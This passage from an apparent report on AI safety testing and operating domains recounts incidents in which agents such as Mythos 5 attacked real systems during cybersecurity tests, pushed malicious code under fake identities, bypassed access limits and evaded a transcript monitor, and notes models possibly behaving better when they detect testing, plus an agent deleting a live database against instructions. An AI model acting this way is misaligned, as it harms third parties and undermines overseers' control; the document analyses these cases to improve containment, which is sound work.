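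The percentages are poor estimates of how often these models would do harm in real use. The automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear limits. In every harmful capture-the-flag run that Anthropic reviewed, the model had also written, correctly, that something about the situation was fake.

### Tests with the internet left on

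The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar accident, but it had connected its agents to the internet deliberately, partly so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

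Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

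On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a milder group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, run commands on a server through a software flaw, and worked around access restrictions. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

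### Rules for containing a test

AISI (2026) said after its investigation that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. In Anthropic's tests, once the connection was open, the only barrier left was a sentence in the prompt, "you have no internet access." Because that sentence was false, it also gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the simulation. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cybersecurity evaluations in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself. It also wants them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), which still apply if the sandbox fails to block access.

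Somebody has to check that the sandbox is sealed, and each party to a contract can easily assume that the other has done it. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments from the same partner. The first was in January, and the problem went unnoticed for about six months. A short script that tried to load a public web page from inside the sandbox would probably have exposed it. That check would not have been enough for OpenAI, because its sandbox was closed until its models exploited an unknown flaw. Anthropic therefore also wants testers to have the model try to escape before the evaluation begins, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

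When a test needs outside connections, testers should limit them to what the task requires. AISI's agents needed to download tools, and a list of approved download sites would have allowed that without letting them contact strangers. AISI already had such controls in its other evaluations. The open connection also damaged the measurements, because some runs were no longer independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

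A run also needs conditions that end it. The early version of Opus 4.6 made its task impossible by accidentally making its own target unreachable. It tried to abort, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's software. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it accessed somebody else's machine. Opus 4.7 and the internal research model also looked elsewhere after making no progress on their intended targets. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. Ending the run automatically when the target goes offline would have helped in at least some of these cases, as would confirming beforehand that the exercise can be solved, which both organisations now require.

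Written limits are a weaker way to stop a run. Anthropic replayed harmful moments from the Mythos 5 transcript, a run of nearly 1,900 actions, and inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A clear limit at the start might still keep a model from going off course, but the replays did not test this.

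Live monitoring would have shortened every one of these accidents. AISI's general security system detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned action, and staff then ended all the runs within an hour. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

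What a monitor catches also depends on what it reads. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the first three incidents. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. But removing the reasoning would have hidden the research model's incident, which the monitor caught only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. A sensible design would run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and act if either run raised an alarm. Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably catch all of these behaviours, but engineers built them after the accidents, so this is weak evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar one.

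The last rule is to tell the people affected, who may not know that anything happened. Anthropic found its first three incidents on 24 July and notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April. AISI alerted GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with it to notify users and remove what the agents had left behind. All of this required complete records of the runs.

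When a model attacks real systems during a test, other people testing it need to know as well. Anthropic knew on 24 July that Mythos 5 had done this, and AISI's accident with the same model began the next day. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. An immediate alert to everyone testing the model could have reached AISI in time.

### What isolation costs

AISI had a good reason to connect its agents to the internet. Human attackers have internet access, so a test without it may underestimate what they could do with a model. A developer who relied on that test might release the model with safeguards that are too weak, and the resulting harm could be much greater than anything an agent did during testing.

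Safeguards are also hard to keep on during failure tests. Anthropic found that the filters on its public models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth, but almost immediately, because the instructions for the exercise describe an attack. With the filters on, testers would learn how well the filters work and almost nothing about the model. They can reasonably switch the filters off if something else prevents harm. In Anthropic's tests, only the network settings were left to do that, and they were wrong. AISI had accepted the risk of open access for earlier models and, by its own account, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

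When a test measures ability, isolating it often has only modest drawbacks. Testers can download the tools in advance, and a model that can break into an accurate copy of a system can probably break into the original. Isolated tests lose some realism because nobody can copy the whole internet, but most exercises do not need the whole internet.

Isolation has a bigger drawback when testing whether a model will respect limits, because a model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave differently. The October investigations somewhat reduce this doubt about simulated tests for harmful behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's evaluation in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results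 in models from other companies. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions that it is in one.

Good behaviour in a simulation is hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. A live test might settle this, but it would put strangers at risk for the sake of a product they may never use. The stronger case is for isolating tests by default and requiring a justification for any exception. Both organisations have moved in that direction. Anthropic will consider internet access for outside tests of unreleased models when it can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its scope.

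### Why the audits had not revealed it

Anthropic's pre-release audits had already found milder forms of both faults. Claude Fable 5 had rationalised price-fixing in a business simulation, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. The audits did not reveal how far a model would take such behaviour.

Anthropic's main explanation is that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real and had no permitted solution. The length of the runs probably mattered too. The replays suggest that a model becomes harder to redirect the longer it has pursued a plan, and Anthropic is now extending its audits to runs of thousands of turns.

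The failure was rare mainly because the conditions for it were rare. The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. An auditor sampling from the same mix of exercises would have needed about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such run. But Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs once Anthropic recreated the conditions, and it acted outside its scope in 21% of AISI's runs. One well-chosen scenario could have revealed the failure in an afternoon. Anthropic has since added such scenarios but expects that other gaps remain.

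The audits also produced a weak warning sign. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle, such as a task made impossible on purpose, and one without them. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, training with a broader set of them lowered the model's average score for biased reasoning from about 4.1 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale.

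## Narrowing what the system is allowed to do

If a team finds a failure it cannot fix, or cannot run enough tests to rule one out, it can still set an operating domain to keep the system away from situations where the failure might happen. An operating domain is the stated set of conditions and tasks for which the team has tested the system and allows it to run.

Narrowing the domain lets the same number of tests cover each kind of case more thoroughly. Suppose the online shop's refund agent handles emails in four languages, about five kinds of product, with six reasons for a return and three payment methods. That makes 360 combinations. A test of 3,000 emails covers each one about eight times, and eight tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above 31%. If the agent handles only English emails about card payments, 30 combinations remain. Each then gets 100 test emails, which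 rule out failure rates above 3% if none of them fails.

Narrowing also brings the test closer to real use. If the agent makes no mistakes in a test that left out a language some customers write in, the shop still doesn't know how it would handle their emails. The omission no longer matters if the agent forwards all of those emails to an employee.

### Limits on inputs, actions, places and times

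Designers can limit what reaches the system, what it can do, or where and when it runs. The shop could limit inputs by having customers pick their order from a list on a web form. It could also cap refunds at $50 each and ten a day, and run the agent only while an employee is on duty.

Limiting a system's inputs and where and when it operates mostly makes failures less likely, because fewer difficult situations arise. This works only if the designers know which situations are difficult. Limiting the system's actions makes failures less severe, even those that nobody foresaw. For example, a cap on refunds applies whatever the cause of the failure.

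Taking actions away can also create a hazard. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes a driverless shuttle that met a truck backing slowly towards it. The truck's driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would have done. The shuttle could not drive in reverse, and the two collided. Before removing an action, designers should check whether the system might need it to escape a dangerous situation.

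### The long tail of special cases

One of the laws the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposes in *3 Laws of Artificial Intelligence* is that unless people carefully restrict how they deploy an AI system, they will face "a long tail of special cases that take decades to discover and fix." Brooks adds that the fixes are themselves "AI-complete", meaning roughly that each is as hard as building a general intelligence.

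Finding and fixing the cases one at a time can be very slow. Suppose 100,000 different rare situations each make a driverless car fail, and each comes up once in 100 million trips. Together they cause a failure about once in 1,000 trips. After a million trips, the company has seen about 1,000 failures, nearly all of them different. If its engineers fix every one perfectly, they have dealt with only 1% of the situations, and the failure rate falls by the same 1%. But if a tenth of the situations occur only on freeways, keeping the cars off freeways removes all 10,000 at once, including the ones nobody has discovered.

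Real failures are rarely spread so evenly. When a few situations cause most of the failures, fixing those situations helps a great deal, and more than the law predicts.

### A drone that flies only in light wind

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) used failures they caused on purpose to set limits for a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They adapted STPA, the method that looks for actions that are unsafe in context, to a drone whose controller is a single neural network. They could not break the network into parts, so they divided the mission into takeoff and open flight, obstacle avoidance, and landing.

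The drone learned by trial and reward over 20 million time steps. Among other requirements, it had to stay at least 25 cm from any obstacle. To test obstacle avoidance, the researchers put a tree between the drone and its target and repeated the flight at five wind speeds, with 20 runs per condition:

| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Still air | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
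| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

In wind of 9 m/s, the drone failed mainly because its evasive movements were too weak or too strong. In still air, replacing the single tree with a cluster of three lowered the success rate to 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to its training conditions, with wind of up to 4.5 m/s and obstacles that do not vary in size.

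The results support some limit on wind. The drone failed once in 20 runs at 4.5 m/s and nine times at 9 m/s, a difference that chance would rarely produce. But there are far too few runs to show that the drone is safe below the limit. By the calculation behind the rule of three, 20 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14%, and one failure in 20 runs rules out only rates above about 22%. Even if the true rate at 4.5 m/s is 5%, a drone that has to avoid ten trees has a 40% chance of failing at one or more of them.

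The success rate also leaves out near misses. In the easiest condition, with still air and a single tree, the drone reached its target every time but sometimes broke the safety requirement to stay at least 25 cm from the tree.

The limit on obstacles restricts the drone's use even more than the limit on wind. Trees in a real forest vary in size and grow in clusters, so the approved conditions exclude much of the work the drone was meant to do. The limits also cover only what the researchers varied. Their method lists fog, sensor noise and delayed controls as further disturbances to test, and a drone that can handle a light wind on a clear day may not be able to in fog.

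More simulated flights would settle some of this with little effort. If 300 flights at each wind speed produced no failures, the researchers could rule out failure rates above 1%, though only for simulated wind. They also added training in stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, which might justify wider limits, but they left the results to later work.

### What happens at the edge of the domain

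A wind limit protects the drone only if someone or something detects that the wind is too strong. The simulated drone had a laser distance sensor, satellite positioning and motion sensors, none of which measures wind directly. Its operator could check a forecast before takeoff, but the wind may rise during the flight. A system has to detect when it has left its domain, stop making decisions that nobody has tested, and then reach a safe state or hand over to a person.

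Varshney describes the reject option, a standard way for a classification model to stop when it cannot give a reliable answer. The model flags the case, and a person examines it instead. For example, a model trained to sort medical scans into those with tumours and those without learns a boundary between the two groups, and it usually gives no answer for scans close to that boundary. This makes sense where there were many training scans, because the boundary lies where the two groups overlap and the cases there are ambiguous.

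The same rule can fail badly far from the training data, because the data there does little to determine where the boundary lies, so distance from it means very little. The tumour model with only ten children's scans in its training set might place a child's scan far from the boundary, report high confidence, and be wrong. Varshney therefore recommends sending rare combinations of features to a person, however confident the model is. A hospital could do this for children with a few lines of code that check the patient's age. But such checks require someone to think of each kind of unusual case in advance.

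Agents can also state how confident they are, and Rabanser and colleagues distinguish two ways of judging those statements. Calibration measures whether stated confidence matches the success rate, and discrimination measures whether an agent is more confident on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong. Good calibration alone does not help an agent decide when to decline. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not show which 20% of the tasks a person should check.

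The right safe state depends on the system. Varshney's examples include the dead man's switch, which stops a train if the driver lets go. Stopping is usually safe for a train, but a drone that switches off its motors falls. A taxi that stops at the kerb is safe for its passengers, but one that stops in the middle of a junction may block an ambulance.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has more experience with operating domains than almost any other developer of AI systems. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company counts 13 operating areas in the United States and had opened freeways to its cars in five of them.

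Within these limits, the cars have a strong safety record. By June 2026 they had driven about 271 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. That is a reduction of 55 crashes, which implies about three instead of 58. Waymo made the comparison itself, and it somewhat overstates the cars' advantage if the human figures include storms during which Waymo parked its cars. A gap this large would probably remain after correcting for that. Cummings wrote in 2021 that self-driving systems could not yet work reliably in rain or snow, and considered slow shuttles in protected environments a sensible use. Waymo's cars now do far more than slow shuttles, but they still have trouble in heavy rain.

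On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on. Detecting the edge of the domain did not prevent the failure, because the car responded wrongly. The same day, Waymo narrowed the domain for all 3,791 cars, with weather controls and map changes that kept them away from faster roads where flooding was likely.

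Waymo's cars continued to get stuck in floods. San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026) reports that another empty car got stuck in a downpour in Atlanta about a month later. On 18 November, several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets in San Francisco before Waymo paused its service there, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that five days later, Waymo paused service at 4 a.m., ahead of forecast storms and unusually high tides. A limit based on a forecast does not require any car to judge the depth of water, but it keeps the whole fleet parked even if the storm turns out to be mild.

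### When every car asks for help at once

Waymo's cars have a version of the reject option, which lets a car request human confirmation of its plan when a situation is unclear. This worked until a power cut on 20 December 2025 darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the requests became a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed the cars to pull over and park.

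Human fallback has limited capacity, and one event can push every car to the edge of its domain at the same time. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 sends one request per hour, and each request takes a minute to answer. About 17 people can keep up if the requests arrive evenly. If a power cut makes every car send a request every five minutes, the company needs 200 people, so a fallback team sized for an average day would be overloaded when it is needed most.

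Waymo's main remedy was to send its cars information about power cuts so that they could pass dark traffic lights "more decisively". This fix is far from AI-complete, so Brooks's claim about fixes is too strong, at least when the system can get information about what is happening from an outside source. But the fix also means that the cars make more decisions without a person confirming them. Waymo says it introduced these confirmations out of caution when its service was much smaller.

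The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules the state has since introduced. Emergency officials can now close an area to driverless cars, and cars already inside must leave. The rules also set standards for the staff who assist the cars remotely. Both provisions address the right problem, but a car that is stuck in the street cannot leave the closed area.

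### Narrowing, repairing and widening again

Waymo has had more difficulty deciding when its cars are ready to return to roads it had taken them off. Its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In some cases the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, and in others it may not have recognised the construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

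The domain then also grew to include a larger service area and a new type of vehicle. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved a revised passenger safety plan for these changes in August.

In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic. The DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson saying these incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" for similar ones in May. Waymo noted that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. It also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

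Construction zones are hard to exclude from an operating domain because crews set them up and move them overnight. Waymo can put planned closures on its maps, but for the rest it depends on the car to recognise the cones. If the car fails to recognise a zone, that one error makes it drive badly there and also disables the safeguard, because the car doesn't detect that it has left its domain. The wrong order record in the shop's fault tree had the same double effect. Waymo's June software partly addressed this by slowing the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which requires less certainty than establishing that it is in one.

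To return to California freeways, Waymo must give the DMV sufficient evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Total mileage would be poor evidence, because most freeway miles contain no construction zone. The relevant number is how many closures the cars have encountered. To show that a car wrongly enters fewer than one in 1,000 closures, the company would need about 3,000 encounters without a wrongful entry, each different enough from the others to count. It could stage many of these on a test track.

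### A narrow job for a general-purpose model

A driverless car's software can only drive, but many AI products use a general-purpose model for one job, and the model keeps its other abilities. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City government chatbot that gave illegal business advice. Limiting a chatbot to one subject does not ensure that its answers on that subject are correct. A general-purpose model may have learned other cities' laws, rules that no longer apply, and mistakes, and it can mix any of these into a fluent answer. The range of questions is also wide, since business owners can ask about hiring, leases or licences in any wording they like.

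A stricter design would let the chatbot show only passages from the city's published rules, with a simple program checking that each passage matches the original word for word. The chatbot could no longer invent a rule, although it might still pick the wrong one. It would also be less useful to someone whose question no single passage answers, and that person would have to ask an official.

### Instructions and enforced limits

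The easiest way to restrict a general-purpose model is to write the limits into its instructions. This often works, but not reliably enough when a failure would be severe. Replit's agent deleted a live database even though its instructions forbade it, and Rabanser and colleagues also cite a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. In Lim and Neo's audits, the written rule stopped only two of the three models. A team that relies on an instruction therefore has to measure how often its own model breaks it, and measure again after every update.

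An enforced limit sits outside the model, in its tools and permissions, like the rules that Doshi and colleagues propose for tool calls. Such limits work only for things that ordinary software can recognise, as three rules for the refund agent show:

| Rule | How software could enforce it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only the card that paid | The payment service rejects any other card | The real buyer makes a false claim |
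| Do not reveal other customers' details | The lookup tool returns only orders placed from the sender's email address | A thief writes from a customer's email account |
| Do not promise what the policy does not allow | The agent can send only approved replies | The agent picks an approved reply that does not fit |

The rule about promises is the hardest to enforce without making the agent much less useful, because no simple program can recognise every misleading sentence. The New York chatbot posed the same problem, since its harmful action was the text itself. For such rules, the shop may have to rely on instructing the agent, test the instruction heavily, and have a person read the replies when a wrong promise would be expensive.

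Enforced limits can also fail, as the stray token at PocketOS and the escape from OpenAI's sandbox showed. Testers should try each forbidden action with the agent's credentials and confirm that the system refuses it. They should also look for other credentials the agent could find, because these add to what it can do, even if nobody meant it to have them.

### The cost of narrowing

A narrower system does less of the work people wanted it for. If the refund agent handles only English emails about card payments, employees still must answer all the others. When too many cases reach them, they may start approving refunds without reading the emails, which defeats the purpose of having people as the fallback.

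Narrowing what a system is allowed to do can make people less safe when the alternative is more dangerous. By Waymo's figures, a pause that moves five million miles of trips from its cars to average human drivers might cause roughly one extra serious crash. That is a good argument against parking the cars on an ordinary day, but a much weaker one against keeping them out of flooded streets and construction zones, because the figures come mostly from easier driving.

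Success also creates pressure to widen the task. Brooks observes in another of his laws that people who see an AI system perform one task immediately estimate its competence at related ones, usually far too highly. Suppose the refund agent makes no mistakes on 3,000 refunds under $50, and the shop's manager proposes raising the limit to $500. The clean record is good evidence about small refunds but much weaker evidence about large ones, partly because the higher limit changes who writes in. A fraudster who would not bother to invent a story for $50 may work hard on one for $500, so the shop should test the agent against such stories before raising the limit.

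## When failures are cheap enough to learn from

A shop that has tested its refund agent on 3,000 invented emails still doesn't know what its real customers will write. It could find out in a few weeks by letting the agent answer some of their emails. Whether that is reasonable depends mainly on how much harm the agent's mistakes would do and whether the shop would notice them in time to stop the experiment.

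### Where mistakes cost little and data is plentiful

Varshney divides uses of machine learning into two types. In Type A applications, a prediction supports a decision that can change somebody's life, such as a medical diagnosis, a loan approval or a prison sentence. In Type B applications, a wrong prediction is usually a nuisance. A streaming service may compress a few seconds of video too much, a web portal may put a dull story at the top of its page, or a transcription program may mistake one speech sound for another.

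Developers of Type B applications can also learn much faster, because they can run A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get different versions of a product. Suppose a portal shows its old ranking of stories to a million visitors, 5% of whom click on the top story, and a new ranking to another million. If the new ranking lowers the figure to 4.9%, the portal will probably detect the difference and will have lost about 1,000 clicks. A hospital that tries a new diagnostic model on 200 patients, and keeps the old one for another 200, can't reliably tell an error rate of 7% from one of 5%. If the new model has the higher error rate, about four more patients get a wrong diagnosis.

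Varshney finds that high-stakes applications are usually also uncertain ones, but sees no reason in principle why they should be. This is a problem because live experiments are then least risky and most informative in the applications where safety matters least.

AI agents often fit neither type. Coding agents carry out enough tasks to supply plenty of data, but a single task can destroy a live database, as happened at PocketOS. Designers have to limit the damage each failure can do before they can safely learn from many of them.

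### Brooks's claim and the deployments of 2026

In IEEE Spectrum's *An Inconvenient Truth about AI* (2021), Brooks claimed that just about every successful AI deployment either has a person somewhere in the loop or would do little harm if it failed. One example is the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner that Brooks's company iRobot launched in 2002. It was too cheap to contain much AI, but at worst it missed a patch of floor and left a dustball behind. That year, iRobot also began sending robots to Afghanistan, and later to Iraq, to help troops disable improvised bombs. A mistake there could kill someone, so a soldier supervised the robot.

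The person in the loop may be the user, who picks the useful result from a page of search results or lifts a stuck robot vacuum off a rug. It may also be an employee the customer never sees. Brooks writes that remote staff helped San Francisco's driverless taxis every couple of minutes, and that one online retailer's checkout-free supermarkets needed an hour or more of remote work per customer.

Waymo's taxis are the hardest case for the claim in 2026. The cars have nobody at the wheel, and a mistake at speed can kill. Remote staff confirm some of the cars' plans, so Brooks could say that a person is still in the loop, but they can't react quickly enough to prevent most crashes. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that handing a decision to a person works only when there is enough time, and that a system acting within milliseconds needs an automatic way to stop. Waymo therefore looks like a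 real exception, made possible by a restricted operating domain and an enormous amount of driving.

The PocketOS agent is weaker evidence for or against Brooks's claim. It had a human user, but the deletion took nine seconds, so the user's presence was no protection. The failure also doesn't contradict Brooks, because his claim is only about successful deployments. The claim is therefore hard to refute, but it is still a useful warning to anyone planning a system with neither expedient.

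According to *The Myth Buster*, an account of an interview with Newsweek, Brooks expects that people will always remain in the loop with language models because the models have no grounding in reality. Officials in Utah are now testing whether an AI system can prescribe drugs with a doctor checking only some of its decisions.

### Five conditions for a live experiment

"Low cost of failure" is too vague to settle whether a particular trial should go ahead. A cheap experiment meets five conditions:

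- Each loss has an upper limit.
- Somebody can reverse it.
- Somebody will notice it quickly.
- Many copies of the system won't cause it at the same time.
- The people who bear it have agreed to.

Ethicists have proposed similar tests. Van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society and sets conditions for it, adapted from those for clinical trials. According to *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, which applies the framework to AI at work, the framework rests on avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy, justice and responsibility. Van de Poel regards the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and expects people to revise them with experience. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, which is about biofuels, says that calling something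 an experiment implies that someone can stop or adjust it, or that people can withdraw.

A wrong refund of $50 meets most of the five conditions. The payment service can reject larger refunds, and an employee who compares refunds with the warehouse's scans each evening will notice the mistake within a day. The shop may never get the money back, but it can afford the loss, and its owner chose to run the trial.

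A wrong refusal is harder to excuse, because it harms a customer who never agreed to take part and who may give up without complaining. The shop could solve this by having an employee check every refusal during the trial. The condition about copies is also partly outside the shop's control. If thousands of shops run the same trial with the same model, a fraudster who finds wording that works can use it on all of them.

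### Why the cap matters most

Suppose the shop lets the agent decide 200 cases, with refunds limited to $50 each. The most it can lose in refunds is

200 × $50 = $10,000

This is true whatever the agent's error rate is. If the owner can afford to lose $10,000, the shop can run the trial without estimating a probability.

Without the cap, the argument depends entirely on the estimate. Suppose some restaurants buy kitchen equipment from the shop for up to $5,000 an order. The table gives the expected loss over 200 cases if every mistake costs the maximum of $5,000.

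| Error rate | With a $50 cap | With refunds of up to $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 | $1,000 |
| 2% | $200 | $20,000 |
| 100% | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |

A test on 3,000 emails with no errors rules out error rates above about 0.1%, but only if real emails resemble the test emails. If fraudsters push the true rate up to 2%, the uncapped trial becomes 20 times as expensive as the shop expected. In the capped trial, the same underestimate costs the shop an extra $190.

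The cap has to be enforced outside the agent and cover every way money can leave. If the payment service pays but reports a timeout, the agent may retry, and a limit of $50 per request would allow $100 on one order. The payment service should keep a running total and stop paying at $10,000.

A limit on refunds also does nothing to limit other kinds of harm. The agent can still email one customer's address to another. To prevent that, the shop needs a separate barrier, such as a lookup tool that returns only the sender's own orders. Designers need a limit or barrier for each serious failure mode they have traced, because leaving out even one can make the whole trial unsafe.

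Staged release extends the same reasoning. If the 200 cases produce no mistakes, the shop can rule out error rates above about 1.5% and might allow another 2,000. The worst possible loss is now $100,000, which may be more than the owner can bear, so the shop could add a rule that stops the agent after $1,000 of confirmed losses. That rule works only as fast as the shop notices mistakes. The most that can go wrong before anyone notices is

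refunds per day × days until someone notices × cap per refund

At 20 refunds a day, the shop risks at most $1,000 before it can react if it checks every evening, and up to $30,000 if it checks every 30 days. Checking more frequently is therefore often a better use of resources than estimating the error rate more precisely.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system can prescribe acne treatments to new patients. The app is for adults. It asks about a patient's medical history, scans the face from five angles and, if appropriate, prescribes a treatment from a short list of drugs that patients apply to the skin. According to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, it covers mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. ABC News' *Medical company announces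 program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | Not stated |

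To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

The pilot does well on most of the five conditions. A cream from a short list can do only limited harm, and a patient can stop using it. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients have weekly check-ins, that human clinicians handle any drug that isn't topical, and that the company sends the state monthly reports. Patients give informed consent. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the pilot lasts 12 months, and the company's terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical harm from the AI's outputs. The pilot's weakest point is that one system treats every patient, so a bad update could affect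 them all at once.

The limit on harm is also less exact than the shop's. The pilot has no equivalent of the payment service that could stop an allergic reaction at a fixed severity, so its safety still depends partly on how likely serious harm is. By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious adverse event would rule out rates above about 3%, and 500 would rule out rates above about 0.6%.

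Even those figures are too favorable to the AI, because in the first stage two physicians can block a bad prescription before it reaches anyone. A clean record there is better evidence about the AI and the physicians together than about the AI alone. Only patients in the second stage take drugs that nobody has checked first. KSL reports that this stage covers about 500 further patients, which would make 0.6% the right limit. If 500 is instead the running total, only 400 patients count and the limit is 0.75%.

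The agreement target is looser than it sounds, because an AI that disagrees with physicians in 7% of cases would still have a 29% chance of reaching 95% agreement on 100 patients. The AI and the physicians can also agree and still be wrong. If the photos don't show what is wrong with a patient's skin, both may make the same mistake, much as the shop's agent and its spending check both relied on the same order record.

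Some harms are too rare or too slow for the pilot to reveal. If one patient in 1,000 has a condition that makes a listed drug dangerous, there is a 61% chance that the first 500 patients include no one with that condition. The first two stages may last only 12 weeks in total, so they could miss a side effect that takes six months to develop. In the third stage, if 1,000 patients a month use the app and six of them get a bad prescription, there is about a 53% chance that the 10% sample includes none of the six. The physicians would then hear of those cases only if a patient reported a side effect or the app escalated the case.

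Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That could be much stronger evidence than the pilot's first 500 patients, but the number of cases doesn't show the error rate. Fadul also hopes eventually to accept patients as young as 13. A clean record with adults would only weakly support that, and younger patients are less able to agree to an experiment.

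### A riskier pilot in the same state

Utah had already allowed a company called Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions with AI. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a program covering 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before they go out and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards.

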